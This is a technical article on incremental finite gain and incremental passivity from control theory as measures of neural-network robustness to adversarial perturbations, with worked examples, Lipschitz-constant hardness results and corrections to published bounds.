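# Incremental finite gain and incremental passivity as measures of neural network robustness

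## Perturbed inputs, network layers and the control theory behind the idea

Incremental finite gain and incremental passivity are properties from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies systems with inputs and outputs. Both relate the difference between two inputs to a system, usually written Δu, to the difference between the resulting outputs, Δy. Incremental finite gain limits how large Δy can be for a Δu of a given size. Incremental passivity limits the direction of Δy, roughly by ruling out changes that go against Δu. Since 2019 researchers have applied both to neural networks, where the two inputs are usually an ordinary one, such as a photograph or a sensor reading, and the same one with a small disturbance added.

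### A small change to a photograph

The best-known disturbance of this kind comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical, but GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints them. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation.

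The size of the shift matters less than its pattern of signs. Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising each pixel value would raise the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the error. They explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the sum moves by about 10.5 if all weights have magnitude 0.01 and ε = 0.007. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.03.

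Their experiments fit this account. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training it on images with random noise of the same magnitude barely helped (86.2% with random signs), whereas training a network of the same kind on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%. Average behaviour under noise is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which incremental gain measures.

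The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. They argue that this happens because the images the network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class have an effective dimension of about 10 to 20. Nearly every image is therefore close to one that the network assigns to a wrong class.

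Salvatore and colleagues also point out that such tests cannot try every perturbation. Testers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might change some of those classifications, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. By contrast, a proven bound on Δy covers every perturbation of a given size, including those no attack has found, but it may be far too pessimistic about the perturbations that actually occur.

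### Two ways to measure a perturbation

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) lists the two common ways to measure how small a perturbation Δu is. The Euclidean norm |Δu| is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The maximum norm |Δu|∞ is the largest change in any single entry.

They can disagree badly about what counts as small. Move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and the maximum norm is 0.031, but the Euclidean norm is 0.031 multiplied by √3,072, or about 1.74. Turn one value from fully dark to fully bright and both norms equal 1. By Euclidean length the faint haze over the whole picture is the larger change, and by the maximum norm the single dot is larger, by a factor of about 32. For n values the general relation is

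|Δu|∞ ≤ |Δu| ≤ √n · |Δu|∞.

Control theory mostly uses the Euclidean norm because passivity is based on the inner product Δu·Δy (multiply matching entries and add), which also gives the Euclidean norm through |Δu|² = Δu·Δu. The resulting guarantees are weaker against maximum-norm attacks. A guarantee for all perturbations of Euclidean length up to r covers all maximum-norm perturbations only up to r/√n, where √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

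### What a layer does to a change

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. In the form that Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give for a basic layer, the output is

y = σ(Wu + b).

Here W is the weight matrix, b is a fixed vector called the bias, and σ is the activation, a scalar function applied to each entry. Training sets W and b. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The leaky ReLU, max(z, az) with a between 0 and 1, multiplies negative numbers by a instead. A convolutional layer fits the same formula because a convolution is multiplication by a large matrix with many repeated entries.

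If two inputs to the layer differ by Δu, the bias cancels and the inputs to the activation differ by exactly WΔu. The activation then scales each entry of that difference by a factor between 0 and 1 for ReLU, or between a and 1 for leaky ReLU. Neither activation can lengthen the difference, so any amplification by the layer comes from the matrix W.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ehrhardt and colleagues use the matrix with rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25) in an example about noisy measurements. This matrix stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2.25, to (2.25, 2.25), and shrinks (1, −1) to a quarter of its length, (0.25, −0.25). The factors for all other directions lie between these two, so the spectral norm is 2.25.

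The factors 2.25 and 0.25 are also the eigenvalues of this matrix, but only because it is symmetric and both are positive. In general, the spectral norm equals the largest singular value, which can be larger than any of the eigenvalues. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) is zero, but the matrix sends (0, 1) to (2, 0) and so has spectral norm 2.

Adding a ReLU and a zero bias to the first matrix makes the response depend on where the inputs lie. Moving the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the output by (2.25, 2.25). Moving it from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) is the same Δu, but the output does not change because the ReLU returns (0, 0) for both inputs.

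### Static maps and systems with memory

Control theory was developed largely for systems with an internal state, a collection of numbers x that the system carries forward in time. The input u changes the state, and the output y depends on both the state and the input. A capacitor's state is its charge, and a recurrent neural network's state is the hidden vector it updates as it processes a sequence. The same input can therefore produce different outputs if the system starts from different states.

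A trained feed-forward network is a static map, because its weights are fixed and it computes each output from the current input alone. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues also class feed-forward networks as static models, and recurrent ones as dynamic, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*.

A feed-forward network is a static map, but some of the literature describes it in the language of dynamic systems, which can obscure this. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, treat a layer's weights and biases as its state and the steps of training as time. The attack comes after training, when the weights and biases no longer change, so their analysis sets the training dynamics aside and works with the fixed map from input to output. Ehrhardt and colleagues instead treat depth as time,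 because a residual layer, which adds its input back to its output, has the form of one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. This analogy is useful for designing layers, but the input image enters only once, at the start, and the network as a whole is still a static map.

### Stored energy and supplied energy

The theory of dissipative systems supplies the common frame for gain and passivity. It starts from bookkeeping. A system has a storage S, a non-negative function of its state, and a supply rate s, a function of its input and output. The system is dissipative if, over any stretch of time,

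storage at the end ≤ storage at the start + total supply in between.

There can be no internal "creation of energy" (van der Schaft, 2017, *Dissipative Systems Theory*). For a capacitor in series with a resistor, the supply rate is voltage times current, the electrical power that flows in, and the storage is the energy in the capacitor. The resistor turns part of the power into heat, so the stored energy grows more slowly than energy is supplied. A charged capacitor can also push current back out, which makes the supply rate negative for a while. This satisfies the inequality as long as the system returns no more energy than it had stored.

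Neither function has to be a physical energy. According to van der Schaft, the two most important supply rates are s = u·y, which defines passivity, and s = ½γ²|u|² − ½|y|², which defines a gain of at most γ.

A static map has no state, so its storage is constant and drops out of both sides of the inequality, leaving the requirement that the total supply over any period is non-negative. Since the input can be held at any value u indefinitely, the supply rate must be non-negative at every u. The condition can therefore be checked at single points rather than over whole histories: u·y ≥ 0 for passivity and |y| ≤ γ|u| for gain. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier workshop paper by Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), makes the same reduction, proving a passivity property of a layer by showing that a supply rate never goes negative.

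### Why the comparison is between two inputs

The inequalities in that form compare an input with zero, which is the wrong comparison for robustness. An attacker starts from an image such as a photograph of a panda, not from the black square that the zero input represents.

A network with two ReLU units shows how much can go wrong. Let

y = max(20u − 200, 0) − max(20u − 210, 0).

The output is 0 up to u = 10, rises to 10 at u = 10.5, and stays there. It never exceeds 0.96 times the input, so the network looks robust when measured from zero. Yet a step from 10 to 10.5 changes the output by 10, twenty times the size of the step. Biases cause another problem. If they make the output nonzero at zero input, no finite γ satisfies |y| ≤ γ|u| there, even if the network responds only weakly to real inputs.

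The incremental form fixes both problems by replacing u and y with Δu and Δy and requiring the inequality to hold for every pair of inputs. For a system with state, *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni, 2022) defines the incremental form by also replacing the state with the difference between two states.

Passivity needs an incremental version as much as gain does. Sepulchre and colleagues use the nonlinear resistor, a standard example from circuit theory. It is passive if its current always has the same sign as its voltage, because the power it absorbs is then never negative. Suppose such a device carries a current of 2 at a voltage of 1, and a current of 1 at a voltage of 2. The power is positive at both points. But from the first point to the second, the voltage rises by 1 and the current falls by 1, so the product of the changes is −1, and the device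 is passive but not incrementally passive. Engineers build oscillators and memory cells from components with this kind of negative resistance.

Engineers use the word "passive" in two senses, neither of which means inert. Control engineers usually mean that a system consumes energy and never produces it, so they count a tunnel diode as passive even though part of its current-voltage curve slopes downward. Circuit designers often mean that a component cannot amplify a signal, so they call the same diode active. For a simple two-terminal device without memory, the designers' sense amounts to incremental passivity.

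### From feedback loops to neural networks

The incremental version is older. According to *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (2021), the engineer George Zames noticed in his doctoral dissertation that the amplification of a nonlinear system generally depends on its input, and he introduced incremental gain to capture the worst case. Sepulchre and colleagues date the dissertation to 1960. Incremental passivity also has roots in work on networks of nonlinear resistors, and mathematicians who study optimisation call it monotonicity.

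Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, turned these ideas into tests for feedback loops, in which a system's output returns to its input. By his first theorem, the loop stays bounded if the gain around it is below one, because a signal then shrinks on each pass. The second uses conicity, a condition that keeps the output within a cone around some multiple of the input. The third uses positivity, the inner-product condition behind passivity, and requires one of the loop's two parts to satisfy a stricter version of it and have finite gain. Zames also obtained parallel results with continuity in place of boundedness. These are the closest to robustness, since continuity means that nearby inputs give nearby outputs.

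In 1972 Jan Willems published the general theory of dissipative systems, which used storage functions and supply rates to connect the input-output view to the study of internal states. Willems measured deviations from one equilibrium, as did most work on nonlinear control in the 1980s and 1990s. Incremental analysis returned to wide attention only in the late 1990s.

Sepulchre and colleagues show that some very simple dynamic models are not incrementally passive, although intuition suggests they should be. One example is a capacitor whose voltage is a nonlinear function of its charge, however regular that function is. Recurrent neural networks face the same difficulty, but static ones avoid it because they have no state.

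The application of passivity to neural networks began with a 2019 workshop paper by Rahnama and colleagues. It dealt with an adversary who could only add the same constant to every input value, and it presented the result as a demonstration of the tools, with little practical importance in itself. Their second paper that year covered general Euclidean perturbations. Also in 2019, according to Bullo and colleagues, other researchers used incremental methods from control theory to compute tight gain bounds for trained feed-forward networks. Research also continues on the feedback loops that Zames had in mind. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) derives conditions that bound the incremental gain of an entire feedback loop containing a neural network.

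## Incremental finite gain and Lipschitz continuity

Let f be a static map, such as a trained feed-forward network, and let U be the set of inputs under consideration. The map has incremental finite gain on U if there is a number γ ≥ 0 such that

|f(u₂) − f(u₁)| ≤ γ|u₂ − u₁| for all u₁ and u₂ in U.

The smallest such γ is the incremental gain. It equals the supremum (least upper bound) of |Δy|/|Δu| over all pairs of different inputs in U. If γ = 3, a perturbation of length 0.1 to any input in U changes the output by at most 0.3, provided the perturbed input also lies in U.

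### One γ for all pairs

This definition requires a single γ that works for every pair of inputs. Rahnama and colleagues instead write that "for any two inputs", there exists a positive gain γ that satisfies the inequality. Read literally, this allows a different γ for each pair. Every function then meets the condition, because one can always choose γ = |Δy|/|Δu| (or any positive number if the outputs are equal), so meeting it gives no protection against any perturbation. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0 satisfies the inequality with γ = 1,000 for the inputs −0.001 and 0, and with γ = 1,000,000 for −0.000001 and 0.

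The usual definition in control theory fixes the constant before the inputs, as in *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems* (2016). Rahnama and colleagues presumably mean the same, since they derive a single gain for the whole system in their first theorem.

With the order corrected, the definition is identical to that of Lipschitz continuity, and the incremental gain is the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define the constant for networks this way. Control theorists also use both names. For example, *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) gives "finite incremental gain" and "Lipschitz continuous" as terms for the same property.

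In control theory the inputs are usually whole signals, and the norms sum squared values over time. For a static map this does not change γ, because checking the inequality at single points is enough, as with ordinary gain.

### The claim that incremental gain is more general

Rahnama and colleagues write that their property is "more general than enforcing Lipschitz continuity", but none of the several reasons they give holds for a static network.

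Requiring the incremental finite gain inequality to hold only locally does not distinguish it from Lipschitz continuity, which can also be local. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the Lipschitz constant over any open set of inputs, and on the same set the two properties coincide.

If the inequality holds with a single finite γ across an interval U, the function is uniformly continuous on U, because keeping |Δu| below ε/γ keeps |Δy| below ε. Rahnama and colleagues also suggest that the inequality may allow discontinuities, but no finite γ works for a function that jumps by 1 at some point inside U. Two inputs on either side of the jump, a distance d apart, require γ to be about 1/d or more, and d can be arbitrarily small.

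A function with finite incremental gain can jump only where U has a gap. For example, let U consist of the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and let f be 0 on the left interval and 1 on the right. The closest inputs with different outputs are 2 apart, so γ = 1/2. This function is also Lipschitz continuous on U, so even in this case incremental finite gain is no more general than Lipschitz continuity.

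The remaining reasons are that the inequality does not require differentiability and does not restrict initial conditions. Lipschitz continuity does not require differentiability either, since the ReLU is Lipschitz but not differentiable at zero, and a trained feed-forward network has no initial conditions to restrict.

The mistake has little effect on the rest of the analysis, because networks built from matrices and leaky ReLUs are Lipschitz continuous on the entire input space. But it means that everything known about Lipschitz constants applies to the incremental gain of such a network, and that this gain is not a new measure of robustness.

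### How far ordinary gain can mislead

*Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), shows that a function f has an ordinary gain of exactly K if |f(u)| ≤ K|u| for every input u, with equality at some nonzero input.

Consider f(u) = u·cos(10u). The cosine never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and it equals 1 at u = π/5, so the ordinary gain is 1. The slope is

f′(u) = cos(10u) − 10u·sin(10u),

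which is about −7.85 at u = 0.785, where the cosine is almost 0 and the sine almost 1. Raising the input from 0.785 to 0.795 lowers the output from about 0.003 to −0.076, a change nearly eight times as large as the change in the input. Further out the swings become steeper, with slopes of about ±10u, so the function has no finite incremental gain on the whole line even though its ordinary gain is 1.

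Systems with memory can also have finite ordinary gain without having finite incremental gain. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) describes how such a system can turn two inputs whose difference has finite energy into outputs whose difference has infinite energy.

Incremental finite gain implies ordinary finite gain if f(0) = 0, because setting u₁ = 0 in the incremental inequality gives |f(u) − f(0)| ≤ γ|u|. Krebbekx, Toth and Das (2024), in *Scaled Relative Graph Analysis of Lur'e Systems and the Generalized Circle Criterion*, state the same condition for systems in general. For a network with biases, f(0) has to be subtracted from the output first.

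### Global, regional and pointwise bounds

How much a value of γ guarantees depends on the pairs it covers.

| Bound | Pairs covered | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Any two inputs | Limits the effect of every perturbation of every input |
| Regional | Any two inputs in a set X | Limits the effect of perturbations that start and end in X |
| Pointwise, up to radius r | One input u₀ and any input within r of it | Limits the effect of perturbations of u₀ up to length r |
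| Slope at u₀ | None a finite distance apart | Nothing about a perturbation of any given size |

The function f(u) = u·cos(10u) has a regional gain of 1 on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, about 8.1 from −1 to 1, and about 99 from −10 to 10. Its pointwise bound at u₀ = 0 is 1 for every radius, because f(0) = 0 makes that bound equal to the ordinary gain. So a pointwise bound can be far smaller than the regional bound on the same interval. It is also sufficient for certifying one photograph, since certification only compares that photograph with other inputs. But it has to be recalculated for each new photograph, whereas a global bound is calculated once.

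The slope at a point is the easiest of the four to compute, but also the easiest to misuse. For example, the unit y = max(100u − 1, 0) has slope 0 at u = 0, and its output stays at 0 until u reaches 0.01. At u = 0.02 the output is 1, fifty times the perturbation. A small gradient at the original image is therefore not evidence of robustness unless something also limits how quickly the gradient can change.

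A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood on which the function has a finite Lipschitz constant. This is weaker than having one constant for all inputs. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use self-attention layers, which replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, with weights that depend on the items themselves. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that standard self-attention is locally but not globally Lipschitz. It cites known upper bounds on the constant that grow with the size of the input. Growing upper bounds do not prove that the constant itself grows, but the paper also cites a theorem that it does, and a small case confirms this.

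If three items have the values t, s and −s, and all of the layer's weights are 1, the new value of the first item is an average of the three, weighted in proportion to exp(t²), exp(ts) and exp(−ts). At t = 0 the three are weighted equally and the average is 0. Its slope in t there is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100, so no single γ bounds the slope for all values of s. A regional bound exists if the inputs stay within a fixed range, as they do when an earlier step in the network limits their size.

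### The largest Jacobian norm

For a differentiable map, the slope generalises to the Jacobian J(u), the matrix whose entries are the rates of change of each output with respect to each input. A very small Δu changes the output by approximately J(u)Δu, so the spectral norm of J(u) is the largest amplification near u. On a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, the incremental gain is the largest of these local amplifications:

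γ = supremum of ‖J(u)‖ over all u in the set.

The gain γ cannot be larger than the largest Jacobian norm. Along the straight line from u₁ to u₂, each small step changes the output by at most that norm times the step's length, and the lengths add up to |Δu|, so the total change is at most the norm times |Δu|. Nor can γ be smaller, because a very short step from the point where the Jacobian norm is largest (or nearly so), in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, changes the output by about the largest norm times the step's length.

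The first half of this argument fails if the line leaves the set. In the example with two separate intervals, the slope is 0 at every input in U, but γ is 1/2. Jordan and Dimakis state a version of the formula for arbitrary open sets, but the same function on the open intervals is a counterexample. Their computations are unaffected because they use bounded polytopes, which are convex. Luo and colleagues include convexity as a condition.

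ReLU networks have kinks where the Jacobian does not exist. Scaman and Virmaux use Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. The supremum of the Jacobian norm over the points where the Jacobian exists is the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, so this supremum is the largest of finitely many matrix norms. For the layer with rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25) and zero bias, the Jacobian norm is 2.25 where both units are active, about 1.60 where only one is, and 0 where neither is. The global incremental gain is therefore 2.25, but on a convex set where only one unit is active, it is about 1.60.

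Software can compute the wrong Jacobian at a kink. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the function y = u as 2u − max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0). The machine-learning library PyTorch takes the ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at u = 0, although the true slope is 1 everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all ReLU networks are free of this problem, in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights and biases.

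The formula can also be used to quickly check published constants. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a Lipschitz constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. If s is the sigmoid's value, its slope is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The value 1 is still a valid upper bound, but it is four times too large for each layer that uses it.

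Searching for the input with the largest Jacobian norm, for example by gradient ascent, gives only a lower bound on γ because the search may stop at a local maximum. The search can therefore show that a network is sensitive, but it cannot certify that the network is robust.

### What the choice of norm changes

The definition does not require the Euclidean norm, and inputs and outputs can use different norms. For maps between finite lists of numbers, the choice of norms does not affect whether γ is finite, but it can greatly change the value of γ.

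The linear model from the panda example has one output and 150,528 weights of magnitude 0.01. If |Δu| is the Euclidean norm, γ is the Euclidean norm of the weight vector, 0.01·√150,528, or about 3.88. If |Δu| is the maximum norm, γ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, about 1,505. Both values are correct. The attack that moves every input value by 0.007 has a Euclidean norm of about 2.72 and a maximum norm of 0.007, so both give an upper bound of about 10.5 on the output change, which the attack reaches.

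Converting a bound from one norm to the other is usually less exact. Since |Δu| ≤ √n·|Δu|∞, a Euclidean gain of γ always implies a maximum-norm bound of √n·γ, which in this model equals the true gain. If instead a single weight is 3.88 and the others are zero, the Euclidean gain and the converted bound of about 1,505 stay the same, but the true maximum-norm gain is only 3.88. The conversion then overstates the gain by a factor of 388. Anyone concerned about maximum-norm attacks therefore has good reason to compute γ in that norm from the start.

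The value of γ also depends on the units of the inputs and outputs. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 multiplies γ by 255 without changing the network's output for any picture. Two networks' values of γ are comparable only if their inputs and outputs have the same scales.

### Why the exact value is hard to compute

Computing γ is routine for a single matrix, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, it is NP-hard to decide whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most a given number. No algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP.

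A small network shows where the difficulty comes from. Let

y = max(2u₁, 0) + max(−u₁ + 2u₂, 0) + max(−u₁ − 2u₂, 0).

The network's weight vectors are (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). At any input away from a kink, the gradient is the sum of the vectors whose units are active, so γ is the length of the longest sum of any selection of them. Here γ is √5, or about 2.24, which is the length of the second vector alone. There are only eight selections to check with three vectors, but about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

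The difficulty of computing γ depends on the norm. If input changes are measured by the sum of their absolute entries, γ is the largest absolute entry of any gradient, which is 2 in the example. This is easy to compute by adding up the positive and negative contributions to each entry separately and taking the total with the larger magnitude. For the maximum norm, γ is the largest sum of absolute entries of any gradient, which is 3 in the example. It can be found by trying every combination of signs for the entries. The computation time doubles with each additional input but grows only modestly with the number of hidden units.

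In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove such results for input convex networks, a restricted class that includes this example. For the Euclidean norm, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) rules out a similar shortcut for exact computation under standard assumptions, even within this class.

Froese and colleagues show that computing the Lipschitz constant of a general ReLU network exactly is NP-hard in all of these norms. They also show, again under a standard assumption, that examining the linear regions one by one is close to the best possible method in the worst case. A network with one layer of 100 hidden units has at most 5,051 regions if it has two inputs, but can have about 19 trillion if it has ten, and a CIFAR-10 image supplies 3,072 inputs.

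Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be NP-hard even when the network has only one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) constructs a one-input network whose layers divide a line into exponentially many intervals. Each interval represents one way of setting n variables to true or false, and the steepness of the output there is proportional to the number of logical conditions that the setting satisfies. Finding the Lipschitz constant therefore means finding the largest number of conditions that any setting can satisfy, a known NP-hard problem. Even approximating the constant within a factor of less than 22/21, or about 5%, is NP-hard. For networks with many inputs, Jordan and Dimakis proved a much stronger limit in the two non-Euclidean norms. Under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can guarantee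 an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description.

These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, finds the exact regional constant for the same two norms by treating each ReLU as either on or off and using a general-purpose optimisation program to solve the problem. It can take exponential time, and they do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. If stopped early, however, it still returns a valid upper bound, which is enough for a robustness guarantee. Multiplying the gains of the layers or solving a linear matrix inequality gives an upper bound with less computation, but the resulting γ is larger than the true one.

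## Incremental passivity, its two indices and the gain they imply

Unlike incremental gain, incremental passivity limits only the direction of Δy. A static map is incrementally passive on a set U of inputs if

Δu·Δy ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs in U.

The inner product equals |Δu||Δy| times the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It must be nonnegative, so the angle can never exceed 90°. The condition requires the output to have as many entries as the input. A function of one number is incrementally passive if it never decreases. To test a system with memory, one runs it twice from the same starting state with different inputs and adds up Δu·Δy over time; the running total must never be negative.

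### Why neither property implies the other

The map y = −u has an incremental gain of 1, but it is not incrementally passive, because Δu·Δy = −|Δu|². Ryu, Hannah and Yin (2019), in *Scaled Relative Graph*, use this map to show that repeatedly applying a map with a gain of 1 may not produce a convergent sequence. From any nonzero starting point, the sequence alternates between two values.

The function y = u³ has the opposite combination. For any two inputs u₁ and u₂,

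(u₂ − u₁)(u₂³ − u₁³) = (u₂ − u₁)²(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²),

and neither factor on the right can be negative, so the function is incrementally passive. But its slope, 3u², has no upper limit, so no finite γ covers all inputs. Even a passive map with finite gain can be very sensitive. For example, y = 1000u is passive and makes every perturbation a thousand times larger. Passivity alone therefore gives no protection against small perturbations.

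A rotation by 90°, which sends (s, t) to (−t, s), lies on the boundary of passivity because the inner product of Δu and the resulting change in output is zero for every pair of inputs. The rotation preserves length, so its gain is 1. Multiplying the output by 1,000 leaves the inner product at zero and raises the gain to 1,000.

### The two indices

Two constants turn passivity from a yes-or-no property into a matter of degree:

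Δu·Δy ≥ δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|² for every pair of inputs in U.

Here δ is the output passivity index, which many papers write as ρ, and ν is the input passivity index. When both are zero, the condition is ordinary incremental passivity. *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices* (2026) describes a positive index as an excess of passivity and a negative index as a shortage, and extends both indices from numbers to matrices.

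The same conditions have other names in optimisation, where the objects of study are often the gradients of functions to minimise. *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* matches the two vocabularies:

| Indices | Name in control theory | Name in optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 and ν = 0 | Incremental passivity | Monotonicity |
| δ = 0 and ν > 0 | Input-strict incremental passivity | Strong monotonicity |
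| δ > 0 and ν = 0 | Output-strict incremental passivity | Cocoercivity |

The gradient of a convex function is monotone. If it also has Lipschitz constant L, it is cocoercive with δ = 1/L. For these gradients, a bound on the gain is therefore equivalent to a positive output index. The 90° rotation, which is not the gradient of any function, is monotone with Lipschitz constant 1 but is not cocoercive for any positive δ.

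A positive δ sets a maximum sensitivity, as robustness requires. A positive ν instead sets a minimum sensitivity. Since Δu·Δy is at most |Δu||Δy|, it implies |Δy| ≥ ν|Δu|, so no two different inputs can have the same output. This can be a drawback in a classifier, which should give nearly the same output for many different pictures of a cat. In *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*, Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022) also warn that requiring ν > 0 may be too conservative, and they allow negative values.

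Every map with a finite gain has a limited shortage of passivity. If the gain is γ, then Δu·Δy ≥ −|Δu||Δy| ≥ −γ|Δu|², so the condition holds with δ = 0 and ν = −γ. *A Geometric Method for Passivation and Cooperative Control of Equilibrium-Independent Passivity-Short Systems* (2019) proves a similar result for deviations of dynamic systems from a steady state, with the looser value ν = −(γ² + 1/4). The converse is false, since y = u³ has no shortage of passivity but its gain is not finite.

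Some works define each index separately. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019), for example, defines the output index as the largest δ that satisfies the combined condition with ν = 0, and the input index as the largest ν that satisfies it with δ = 0. The two values need not satisfy the condition together. For y = u, each index is 1, but the pair δ = 1 and ν = 1 would require |Δu|² ≥ 2|Δu|². This map satisfies the condition exactly when δ + ν ≤ 1. In what follows, δ and ν are always a pair that satisfies the combined condition.

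### From the indices to a sector and a gain

If δ is positive, dividing the condition by δ and completing the square gives

|Δy − cΔu| ≤ r|Δu|, where c = 1/(2δ) and r = √(1 − 4δν)/(2δ).

For a given Δu, the possible values of Δy thus fill a ball centred at cΔu with radius r|Δu|. This is the incremental form of the conicity that Zames used for feedback loops. McCourt and Antsaklis (2009) show in *Connection Between the Passivity Index and Conic Systems* that conicity and passivity indices also lead to the same stability condition for such loops.

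The line through Δu enters and leaves the ball at aΔu and bΔu, where

a = (1 − √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ) and b = (1 + √(1 − 4δν))/(2δ).

These are the sector slopes. For a function of one number, they are simply the lowest and highest values that the ratio Δy/Δu may take. They satisfy a + b = 1/δ and ab = ν/δ, so one can also go from the slopes to the indices:

δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b).

The point of the ball farthest from the origin is bΔu, so the incremental gain is at most b. This is the smallest bound that holds for every map with these indices, because y = bu satisfies the condition and has gain b. A particular map with the same indices may have a smaller gain.

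The matrix with rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25) provides a check. The smallest and largest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix can serve as the sector slopes, so a = 0.25 and b = 2.25. This gives δ = 1/2.5 = 0.4 and ν = 0.5625/2.5 = 0.225. Converting back, √(1 − 4δν) = √0.64 = 0.8, so the upper slope is (1 + 0.8)/(2δ) = 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, which is the matrix's spectral norm.

No pair with δ ≤ 0 limits the gain, because y = ku then satisfies the condition for every sufficiently large k.

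### Two looser bounds and a sign error

The best-known bound on the gain is 1/δ. If ν ≥ 0, dropping the ν term leaves δ|Δy|² ≤ Δu·Δy ≤ |Δu||Δy|, and dividing by δ|Δy| gives |Δy| ≤ |Δu|/δ. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) likewise describes output-strict passivity as a sector with upper slope 1/δ. The exact bound, b = 1/δ − a, is smaller whenever ν is positive, because a is then positive too.

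If ν is negative, then a is negative, b exceeds 1/δ, and the bound 1/δ fails. For example, with δ = 1 and ν = −2, the map y = 2u satisfies the condition, since 2|Δu|² ≥ 4|Δu|² − 2|Δu|², but its gain is 2 and the bound is 1. Rahnama and colleagues state the bound as a theorem for every δ > 0, but their definition allows negative ν, so the theorem is correct only with the added assumption ν ≥ 0.

They also derive a second bound, for positive δ and ν:

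|Δy| ≤ √(1/δ² + 2ν/δ)·|Δu|.

The derivation starts from the fact that |Δu − δΔy|² cannot be negative, which gives Δu·Δy ≤ |Δu|²/(2δ) + δ|Δy|²/2. Substituting this into the two-index condition and rearranging gives

|Δy|² ≤ (1/δ² − 2ν/δ)|Δu|²,

with a minus sign where Rahnama and colleagues have a plus. For positive ν, their version is still a true bound, because it is larger than the correct one. But it changes in the wrong direction. Raising ν makes the condition stricter, and since the slopes add up to 1/δ, it raises the lower slope and reduces the upper one by the same amount. The gain bound should therefore fall as ν rises, whereas theirs grows. If ν is negative, −ν equals |ν|, so √(1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ) is a valid bound for either sign and has the correct dependence only for negative ν.

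### The angle between the two changes

Positive indices limit the direction of Δy more tightly than passivity does. The square (√δ|Δy| − √ν|Δu|)² cannot be negative, so

δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|² ≥ 2√(δν)·|Δu||Δy|.

The left side is at most Δu·Δy. If θ is the angle between Δu and Δy, dividing by |Δu||Δy| gives cos θ ≥ 2√(δν), or

θ ≤ arccos(2√(δν)).

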